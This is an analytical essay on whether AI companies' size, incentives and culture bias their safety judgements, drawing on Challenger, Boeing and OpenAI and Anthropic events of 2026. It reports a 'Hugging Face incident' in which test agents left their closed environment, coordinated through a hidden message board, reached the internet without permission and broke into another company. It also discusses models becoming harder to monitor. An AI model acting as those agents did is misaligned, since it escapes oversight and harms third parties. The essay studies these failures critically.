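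As with averaging, having more people report the same concern helps only to the extent that their reports don't depend on the same managers. If each manager has an 80% chance of passing a concern on, and ten people report it through entirely separate chains of five managers, the chance that at least one report arrives is 98%. If all ten chains share their top three managers, the chance is at most 0.8³, or 51%, because any of those three can stop every report.

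### What insiders say about growth

The best descriptions of how growth changes AI companies come from people who have worked in them, but those who choose to talk may not be typical.

The OpenAI employee wrote that the company had roughly doubled in size every year they had been there, and that such growth inevitably makes the culture "splinter". Recruits from Google and Amazon bring their old habits and gather with others from the same company, forming what the employee called little "googletowns" and "amazontowns". This splintering would weaken any common commitment to safety. It might also make people's errors less alike, since former Google and Amazon engineers learned their assumptions in different places.

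Promotion pushes the groups back towards similar priorities. According to the employee, the company promotes people and gives them more resources when their work is obviously useful to it. Alignment research does much better if its supporters can argue that it will improve a model's abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a product already on sale. The employee thought this explained why so much of the work was about aligning the current model rather than AGI. As a result, the problems that get attention are mostly ones Wei Dai would call legible, and people working on obscure dangers find it harder to get promoted.

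The employee thought it normal that most colleagues had no strong views about where AI was heading, and doubted that the average Waymo employee has firm beliefs about the future of self-driving cars. Another commenter replied that this had not always been normal at OpenAI, where people with strong views had worked and then left. Both could be right, because in a company that doubles each year, recent recruits soon outnumber everyone else even if no one leaves.

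Anthropic has grown even faster. When Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, about forty people worked in its San Francisco office. By September 2026, the company had about 5,300 employees, more than four in five of whom had joined since the end of 2024.

In the *Fortune* article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that three former employees and two people familiar with the company said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees had come from the AI safety community. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. Interviews with five people can't show how common the problem is in a company of 5,000, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't rule it out.

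*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes such problems at the company when it was still small. Vendrov thought its alignment research didn't add up. He had expected to help set the strategy, but found that people had mostly settled it already. But his colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win the arguments. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. At lunch someone said they were all there because of existential risk, and a teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. After an awkward pause, the subject changed.

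Vendrov also describes leaders who responded well to criticism, so the pressure he felt came partly from respect for the people around him. His account shows that someone can stay silent even in a group of forty people who talk freely. He warns that he was junior, is working from memory, and remembers emotional moments best. He calls today's Anthropic a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets" and says he has little idea what happens there now.

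To keep the larger company together, Amodei spends a third or perhaps 40% of his time on its culture, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Every two weeks he talks to the staff for an hour about strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, and answers questions. Amodei thinks this has been very successful, and says that everyone at the company trusts everyone else's reasons for working there.

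Regular talks like these let the chief executive reach 5,000 people without going through five layers of managers, and questions let staff raise some of their doubts with him. They also mean that everyone hears the same arguments from the same persuasive person. The whole company benefits if he is right, but any mistake he makes becomes part of the common error that a larger staff can't average out. People who have faith in their colleagues' motives may also check their colleagues' conclusions less carefully.

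### How Challenger came to seem safe

The best-known study of how a large organisation can gradually misjudge a danger is about the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that cold would stop the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, from holding back hot gas. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

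The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years and found no sign that managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to meet a schedule. They sincerely believed the launch was safe. She called the process that led them there the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety standards because earlier breaches did no visible harm. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, set out how it happened:

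1. Engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of the rings, and they documented the damage openly.
2. The shuttle came back safely anyway, so people took the flight as evidence that some erosion was acceptable.
3. The next time they found erosion, it was within what they had already accepted.
4. Delays put pressure on the launch schedule, and the burden of proof changed sides. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop it had to show that it was unsafe.

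The mistake in the second step is easy to measure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last mission. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 flights without a disaster was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have raised their confidence in the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%, and the erosion was a reason to lower it again.

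Vaughan also wrote about structural secrecy, where the ordinary division of work keeps safety information from people who need it, even if nobody tries to hide anything. The presidential commission on the accident found that the most senior officials who approved the launch didn't know that Thiokol had at first recommended against it, or that its engineers still objected after their managers gave way.

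The commission also found a pattern in temperature records that were already available before the launch. The discussion the night before had covered only flights with damaged rings, some warm and some cold, and left out the undamaged flights that would have made the danger obvious. When the commission included them, it found damage on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

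Barkett and colleagues find similar patterns in two other disasters. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, often without reporting them. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after Boeing had given software in the aircraft more and more control while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing had judged each change acceptable, and its employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator.

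### Does the same thing happen at AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions behind these disasters all exist in AI development. Developers compete hard, so anyone who asks for a delay has to justify it. When a model passes its tests and its release goes smoothly, people take that as evidence that the model and the tests are good. Safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information. Developers write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety rules, much as Boeing did.

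The last of these is the easiest to confirm, because the policies are public. The claim about successful releases is also plausible. As with the shuttle, a run of safe releases is only weak evidence that the risk is low. It is even weaker evidence about the next model, which may have abilities that no earlier model had, whereas NASA launched much the same vehicle each time.

But the four researchers describe their contribution as conceptual rather than empirical, and they acknowledge that they can't show why a developer loosens its safety policy. It may have grown used to danger, or it may have learned that the old rule was badly designed. They suggest that a change due to learning should follow new information about safety, while one due to normalisation should follow moves by competitors. This distinction is hard to apply to a single case. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, for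 example, it cited both unclear test results and rivals that might not stop.

They also point out that investigators could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a warning or an ordinary quirk. That makes deviance harder to identify and correct. However, AI developers employ large safety teams and talk about catastrophic risk far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The researchers reply that knowing about a risk doesn't prevent normalisation, but concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify".

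A larger problem is that they studied only disasters. They chose cases with unusually full records, which organisations rarely release unless something has gone badly wrong. They write that the cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

Suppose 1,000 organisations do dangerous work, ten of them have a disaster, and investigators find that nine of the ten had overruled worried engineers. If 600 of the other 990 had done the same, the chance of a disaster was about 1.5% for organisations that overruled their engineers and 0.3% for those that didn't, so overruling them was a real warning sign. If 891 of the 990 had done it, the chance was 1% either way, and overruling engineers wasn't a warning sign. Investigators who study only the ten disasters can't tell which is true.

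Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This is good evidence that the process is common, but something so common can't by itself explain why some organisations have disasters and others don't. None of the three case studies compares a large organisation with a small one doing the same job.

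### Large organisations that handle danger well

Since the 1980s, other researchers have studied what they call high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Their usual examples include air traffic control, some nuclear plants and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A large carrier has a crew of around 5,000, close to Anthropic's headcount, many of whom are young and will soon move to another post. The crew launches and lands aircraft at short intervals on a crowded deck, near fuel and weapons.

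The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe the habits such organisations share. People treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong with the system, whereas NASA treated ring erosion as a sign that the design could cope. They distrust convenient labels. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the deck can halt flight operations, so a warning doesn't have to pass through five layers of managers.

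These examples show that an organisation of several thousand people can manage a serious hazard well. But researchers picked them for their good records, which is the opposite flaw to that of the disaster studies. Some may have been partly lucky, and other organisations with the same habits may have failed. Aircraft carriers also have advantages that AI developers lack. Their crews practise the same operations thousands of times, find out within seconds whether a landing went well, and aren't under commercial pressure to move faster than competitors.

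Good habits can also fade. In 2003, 17 years after the Challenger disaster, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers treated it as a familiar maintenance problem.

Large organisations can more easily afford people whose job is to disagree. Thirty full-time reviewers would be under 1% of Anthropic's present staff, but would have been three quarters of the people in the office that Vendrov joined. The benefit depends on how independent the reviewers' errors are of everyone else's. Suppose ten outsiders estimate the same risk as the 5,000 employees in the earlier example, whose average has a typical error of 5.5 points. The outsiders' errors are correlated with one another (again with ρ at 0.3) but not with the staff's. If the company gives each group's average equal weight, the typical error falls to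 4.1 points. Hiring another 5,000 people like the present staff would leave it at 5.5. Using reviewers who own shares and report to the same executives would give an error somewhere between the two.

Small organisations often have no such check, and outsiders may not be watching them closely. OceanGate, a small company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, declined to have an independent body certify its submersible. In 2018 it dismissed its director of marine operations after he raised safety concerns. The vessel imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board. US Coast Guard investigators later concluded that the company had used dismissals and threats of dismissal to discourage staff from speaking up. Warnings had to pass through very few layers to reach the chief executive, but he was also the person most committed to carrying on.

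A small, secretive AI team could have the same weakness. It would have fewer people to find its mistakes, and regulators and journalists might not know enough to ask about them. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus and warn investors about its risks, and its size attracts reporters and officials. Large companies get these outside checks, but they also have big shareholders and a share price that employees follow every day.

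None of the studies above isolates the effect of size on an AI developer's judgement. Anthropic's history doesn't isolate it either, because as its staff grew more than a hundredfold, its revenue, its employees' wealth, the strength of its competitors and the power of its models also grew. Any of these could have changed how people there judge danger. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly similar in size, so headcount is unlikely to explain much of the difference between them.

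## What does the record of AI companies show?

Nobody can observe a company's bias directly, but a biased company should leave a different record from an unbiased one. Three things would count as evidence of bias:

- The company's judgements err repeatedly in the direction that suits it.
- Outsiders who see the same data come to less comfortable conclusions.
- Disagreeing costs people their jobs, money or influence.

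All three can have innocent explanations. Outsiders mostly hear about mistakes that end badly. When a team stops an experiment for no good reason, it loses a few days' work and journalists don't hear of it. The known mistakes will therefore look reckless on the whole, even at a company that errs just as often on the side of caution. Suppose a company has six known mistakes about safety, and all six favour carrying on with its work. The chance of this would be only 1.6% if each mistake were equally likely to go either way, but that calculation assumes outsiders are equally likely to hear about both kinds. This selective reporting matters less when a company has written down an estimate and somebody else has checked it.

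Outsiders have biases too, and a company can have a good reason to dismiss somebody who happens to disagree with it. The test also can't distinguish self-deception from deliberate deception, because both lead to errors in the same direction, though what people wrote in private sometimes shows which it was.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm working for the new board later concluded that a breakdown of trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

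In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up their team. The same month, journalists revealed that people leaving the company could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the condition. OpenAI dropped it and said the company had never taken anyone's shares back.

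Those exit agreements are good evidence that dissent was costly, because their written terms set a financial penalty for criticism. The board crisis is more ambiguous. The directors who challenged Altman lost their seats, but the staff may have backed him because they trusted him, because a share sale was pending, or both.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they were cooperating through an improvised message board inside its network. The first note appeared there on 12 May. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several occasions when staff saw part of what was going on:

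| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
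| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the agents' shared software system had been taken over | OpenAI shut the system down, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests, linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. When OpenAI later realised that its agents were involved, 69 days had passed since the first note on the message board.

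The internal team made its observation in May, forty days before the incident of 5 July. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. The gap looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, which can arise without wishful thinking.

The decision of 27 June is different, because the responders did know about the message board. They may still have made a reasonable choice. Suppose one alert like this in a hundred leads to harm, and stopping the test would waste $100,000 of work. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $10 million. But staff who have seen many harmless alerts may underestimate the chance of harm, much as NASA's managers did after each safe flight.

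All three early responses let the work continue or restart quickly. They shouldn't be counted as three independent mistakes, because anyone who hadn't heard what happened in May was more likely to misjudge what happened in June and July. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI also says the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched many of these off to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks the model, but a monitor that only alerts staff would hardly have changed the results. OpenAI now plans an alert system that should notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and it expects staff to pause the work if nobody can respond quickly enough.

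Three outside researchers investigated and spent six days in total at OpenAI, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave them fuller transcripts in mid-August, after they pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.

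Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, while the investigators say they covered 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the observation in May. The investigators also studied the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's decisions, so their work can't show whether an outsider with the same information would have stopped the test on 27 June.

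### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also stopped work when stopping was expensive. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model behind most of the break-in. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the Astra pause as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development over cybersecurity concerns.

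In 2025, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" if a model's abilities became "critical" before strong safeguards were ready. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the company of this commitment in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the critical level and locked it down, although Altman still wanted to release it soon.

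The broadest pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since removed live internet access from frontier training and says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

In May, OpenAI continued training after staff had seen agents reach the internet, but in September it stopped its most important work for 11 days after a similar discovery. This is evidence that OpenAI doesn't always carry on, and suggests that it learned from July. But by September the whole industry was watching, and attorneys general from 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, so carrying on had become risky for the company too. Karnofsky's King Lear problem applies to companies as well as to models, because good behaviour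 under observation doesn't show how they would behave unobserved.

OpenAI eventually released Astra, although its own documentation described the model as harder to monitor. Monitoring here means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If that is harder, the next dangerous plan is harder to catch. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors who also support whistleblowers criticise OpenAI for releasing the model anyway.

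### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the Associated Press quoted OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

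The three replied in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and each gives a different account:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says he tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them.
- Balesni worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
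- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. If these accounts are right, two of the three lost their jobs over contact with the people who were supposed to check OpenAI's work.

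They could be sincere about safety and still have broken a rule by sharing too much, and a company does need to protect its secrets. But the letter says the rules for this investigation were not yet settled, which makes it hard for either side to prove its case. OpenAI could strengthen its account by showing that it had dismissed people who shared similar information for commercial reasons. Koch and the two co-authors complain that the company repeated the accusation without giving more evidence.

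Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues may now be more cautious. Suppose an employee would lose $5 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed them, and thinks there is a 0.1% chance of being dismissed for speaking frankly to an outside evaluator. The expected loss is $5,000. If the dismissals raise their estimate to 2%, the expected loss rises to $100,000. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but the researchers had left the company and couldn't observe this from inside. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outsiders.

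### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) offers a cleaner test because outsiders used the company's own data to check a written estimate of how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more computing power.

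In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

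A threshold makes a tiny difference look decisive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty around 1.97 were that wide, the true figure would have a nearly one-half chance of exceeding two. Even if Anthropic was right to think its estimate too high, the public wording hid how close the estimate was to the threshold.

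METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. The private report shows that Anthropic's staff knew this was possible, so at least part of the problem was what the company told the public, not what its staff believed.

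It is less obvious that the wording suited Anthropic. Crossing its own threshold would have been awkward a few months before it sold shares, but investors might also like to hear that AI is doubling the speed of a company's research. Amodei also warned in September that AI was helping to build its successors. A simpler explanation is that people who write reports prefer a definite answer, such as "not yet", to an uncertain one.

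In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the previous report, the February edition, saying that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample, the questions and the framing made the results weak evidence. So in METR's view, Anthropic's reports were too reassuring on this subject twice in a row. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a reviewer looking for danger is less likely to complain that a company has been too pessimistic.

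### What METR found, and what readers can check

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also made its own estimate, after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

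Readers can't easily judge between these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who fears an AI race, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

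In early November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met it. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the threshold covers both expected and observed progress, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting METR's view of August. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the redacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed it.

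The amendment came nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, when bad news was most likely to affect the price. But investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so here Anthropic had a legal interest in disclosing it. The episode shows how a company may describe the same facts differently when the penalty for being wrong changes.

### Coxon's resignation

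Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had worked on pretraining, so his job had been to make models more capable rather than safer. He says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Executives choose moderate words for the press, he adds, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

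If he is right, Anthropic's leaders see the danger and understate it in public, so they aren't in denial of the kind Bénabou described. Their reassuring statements would be less trustworthy because the leaders weren't being candid, not because they had misjudged the danger.

Colleagues who stayed supported part of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and he still worked there when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) appeared two days later. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is evidence against the idea that warnings always fade as they pass up through layers of managers. Fortune (2026) reported Marks's view that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

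Hubinger and Marks could apparently say alarming things without losing their jobs, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates bad news. But Amodei had largely said the same things himself. A harder test would be whether a senior employee could say publicly that Anthropic should stop building frontier models and still keep their influence. Coxon made his criticism as he left. Nolan reported that by November Coxon was speaking at a protest outside the company's headquarters.

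### What staff and companies have volunteered

The July 2026 employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* is also evidence against the idea that companies silence their staff. Its signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

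Most of them risked little by signing. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it, so their employees who signed were agreeing with their employer. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 people at OpenAI signed. They made up between 5% and 9% of its workforce, depending on how much of its planned hiring the company had completed. The others may have disagreed, been too busy, or never seen the statement.

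Some signers went further in comments under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* website that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to survive. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. They don't sound like members of a group that has agreed to ignore bad news, but they may still share the belief that their own company should carry on until everyone can stop together.

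Companies have also published damaging information about themselves, and the most useful disclosures are those that nobody outside could have forced. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, Anthropic revealed in its August report that it had failed for 11 months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards. The lapse led the company to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

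The models had become more powerful, so the rise in estimated risk doesn't by itself show that the old estimate was biased. The 11-month gap is stronger evidence, because it meant that Anthropic had been too optimistic about a danger that already existed. Anthropic found and announced the mistake itself, which a company intent on hiding its errors would not have done. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of these reports, but that they reveal alarming things Anthropic didn't have to disclose. He is assuming, though, that the company hasn't left out the most alarming ones.

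OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face incident and let outsiders study its agents. Koch and two co-authors object that it spoke up only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. This objection is weak, since OpenAI says it discovered its own role on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Their objection about a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents also attacked is stronger, because they say the company kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found out. Altman said of such delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

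### How far to trust the evidence

Several of the strongest critics, including Coxon, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers, no longer work for the companies they criticise. People who leave aren't a random sample of staff, and those who then speak publicly are even less representative. Suppose that 5% of a company's 5,000 employees think it is reckless. In a year, a fifth of them leave and one in ten of those speaks out, producing five public critics. Of the other 4,750 employees, a tenth leave and one in 250 of those publicly defends the company, producing about two defenders. The public would hear mostly criticism, although 95% of the staff disagreed with it.

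Employees who stay at AI companies are no more representative than those who leave. They often own shares, and they have reasons to keep on good terms with their employer. The best evidence from either group is something others can check, such as a date, a document or an admission that hurts the speaker's own interests.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's view that senior people worry most. (Executives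 could be very worried in general and still misjudge a particular model.)

The companies didn't deny that their staff were having this debate. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even if that put it at a disadvantage. The article is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but not of how common it is. Two dozen people would be about a quarter of 1% of the two companies' combined staff of around 10,000 or more, and some of the sources work elsewhere.

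*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. The figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. It covers concerns about a product's abilities or accuracy as well as its safety, so it would include somebody who didn't mention an exaggerated sales claim. The figure deserves no weight, because nobody can tell what it represents without knowing how many people answered, where they worked and how the agency found them.

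Independent reviews avoid some of these problems, but the companies set the terms:

| Review | What the reviewers could use | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, August, on OpenAI's agents | Six days on site, and transcripts | OpenAI could redact, but removed nothing important beyond what the reviewers noted |
| Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or block the whole review, and did neither |
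| METR, November, on Anthropic's acceleration | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

The November review is the most heavily redacted, but its terms were better in one respect, because METR had the right to tell readers that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have stopped publication, and readers might never have known that a critical review existed.

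## Do developers and their critics behave like rival tribes?

When a company can redact the evidence, readers have to fall back on trust, and by late 2026 many of Anthropic's old friends had stopped trusting it. It is tempting to call the quarrel tribal, but people also fall out over real disagreements, so the word is useful only if evidence could show that it doesn't apply. People behave tribally to the extent that they:

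- judge a claim by who makes it, beyond what the speaker's record and interests justify
- favour their own side even when this costs them something they say they want
- punish members who agree with the other side

One sign of tribalism is that people change their minds about a proposal when somebody puts a different group's name on it, but discounting a company's reassurance because the company profits from it isn't tribal. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated the effect of party labels in *Party over Policy* (2003). Liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy if he told them that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if he told them that Republicans did. Most of them thought they had judged the policy on its content. Somebody could run the same experiment on AI by showing everyone one safety plan, but telling some people that it came from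 Anthropic and others that it came from a group campaigning for a pause.

### How little it takes to make a group

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to find the least that would make people favour their own group. In his first experiment, published in 1970, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a Bristol school guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters told some that they tended to guess too high and others that they tended to guess too low, but had actually assigned them to the two groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could never give money to himself. Most boys gave more to members of their own group. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys usually split the money fairly.

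A second experiment, with 48 boys, sorted them by a supposed preference for the painter Klee or Kandinsky. It tested whether they would favour their group at a cost. One of the sheets in these studies offered 13 pairs of payments, including these three:

| | One end | Middle | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in own group gets | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Boy in other group gets | 1 | 13 | 25 |

Each extra point for the boy in the chooser's own group gave the other boy two more. With 19 points, the first boy finished six behind the other boy's 25, while with 7 he finished six ahead of the other boy's 1. A chooser who cared only about his group's earnings would always pick 19. Tajfel found that the wish to come out ahead pulled choices away from 19, though the choosers also cared about fairness.

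Later work confirms the effect but suggests it is modest. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) combined 212 results from real and artificial groups and found that people cooperated more with their own group than with others, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, a random person dealing with their own group would be more generous than a random person dealing with another group about 59% of the time. Favouritism also depends on the circumstances. In a 1993 experiment by David Karp and colleagues, it disappeared when participants received a fixed payment and so had nothing to gain from their group's goodwill. Amélie Mummendey and colleagues found little of it when people handed out unpleasant noise instead of money.

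A label can therefore make people favour their own side slightly, and they probably favour it more when they depend on one another. People who work on AI share employers, funders and friends as well as labels. Unlike Tajfel's groups, though, people who argue about AI have something to disagree about.

### The camps in 2026

| Camp | View of the danger | What they want | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
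| Careful builders | Serious, possibly extinction | To build advanced AI with strong precautions and regulation | Many of Anthropic's staff |
| Halt advocates | Catastrophe is likely with present methods | To stop until people know how to proceed safely | MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI |
| Accelerationists | Delay and central control are worse | To build AI as fast as possible | Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement as "Beff Jezos" |
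| Ordinary-technology view | Takeover by AI is speculative | To handle AI as people have handled earlier technologies | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is close to the ordinary-technology camp. His *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* responds to Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who had said that AI could kill all humans. Newport explains that such systems are ordinary programs that prompt a language model for the next action, carry it out, and repeat. This describes AI agents fairly, but it doesn't show what they can't do, and the systems that broke into Hugging Face were also agents.

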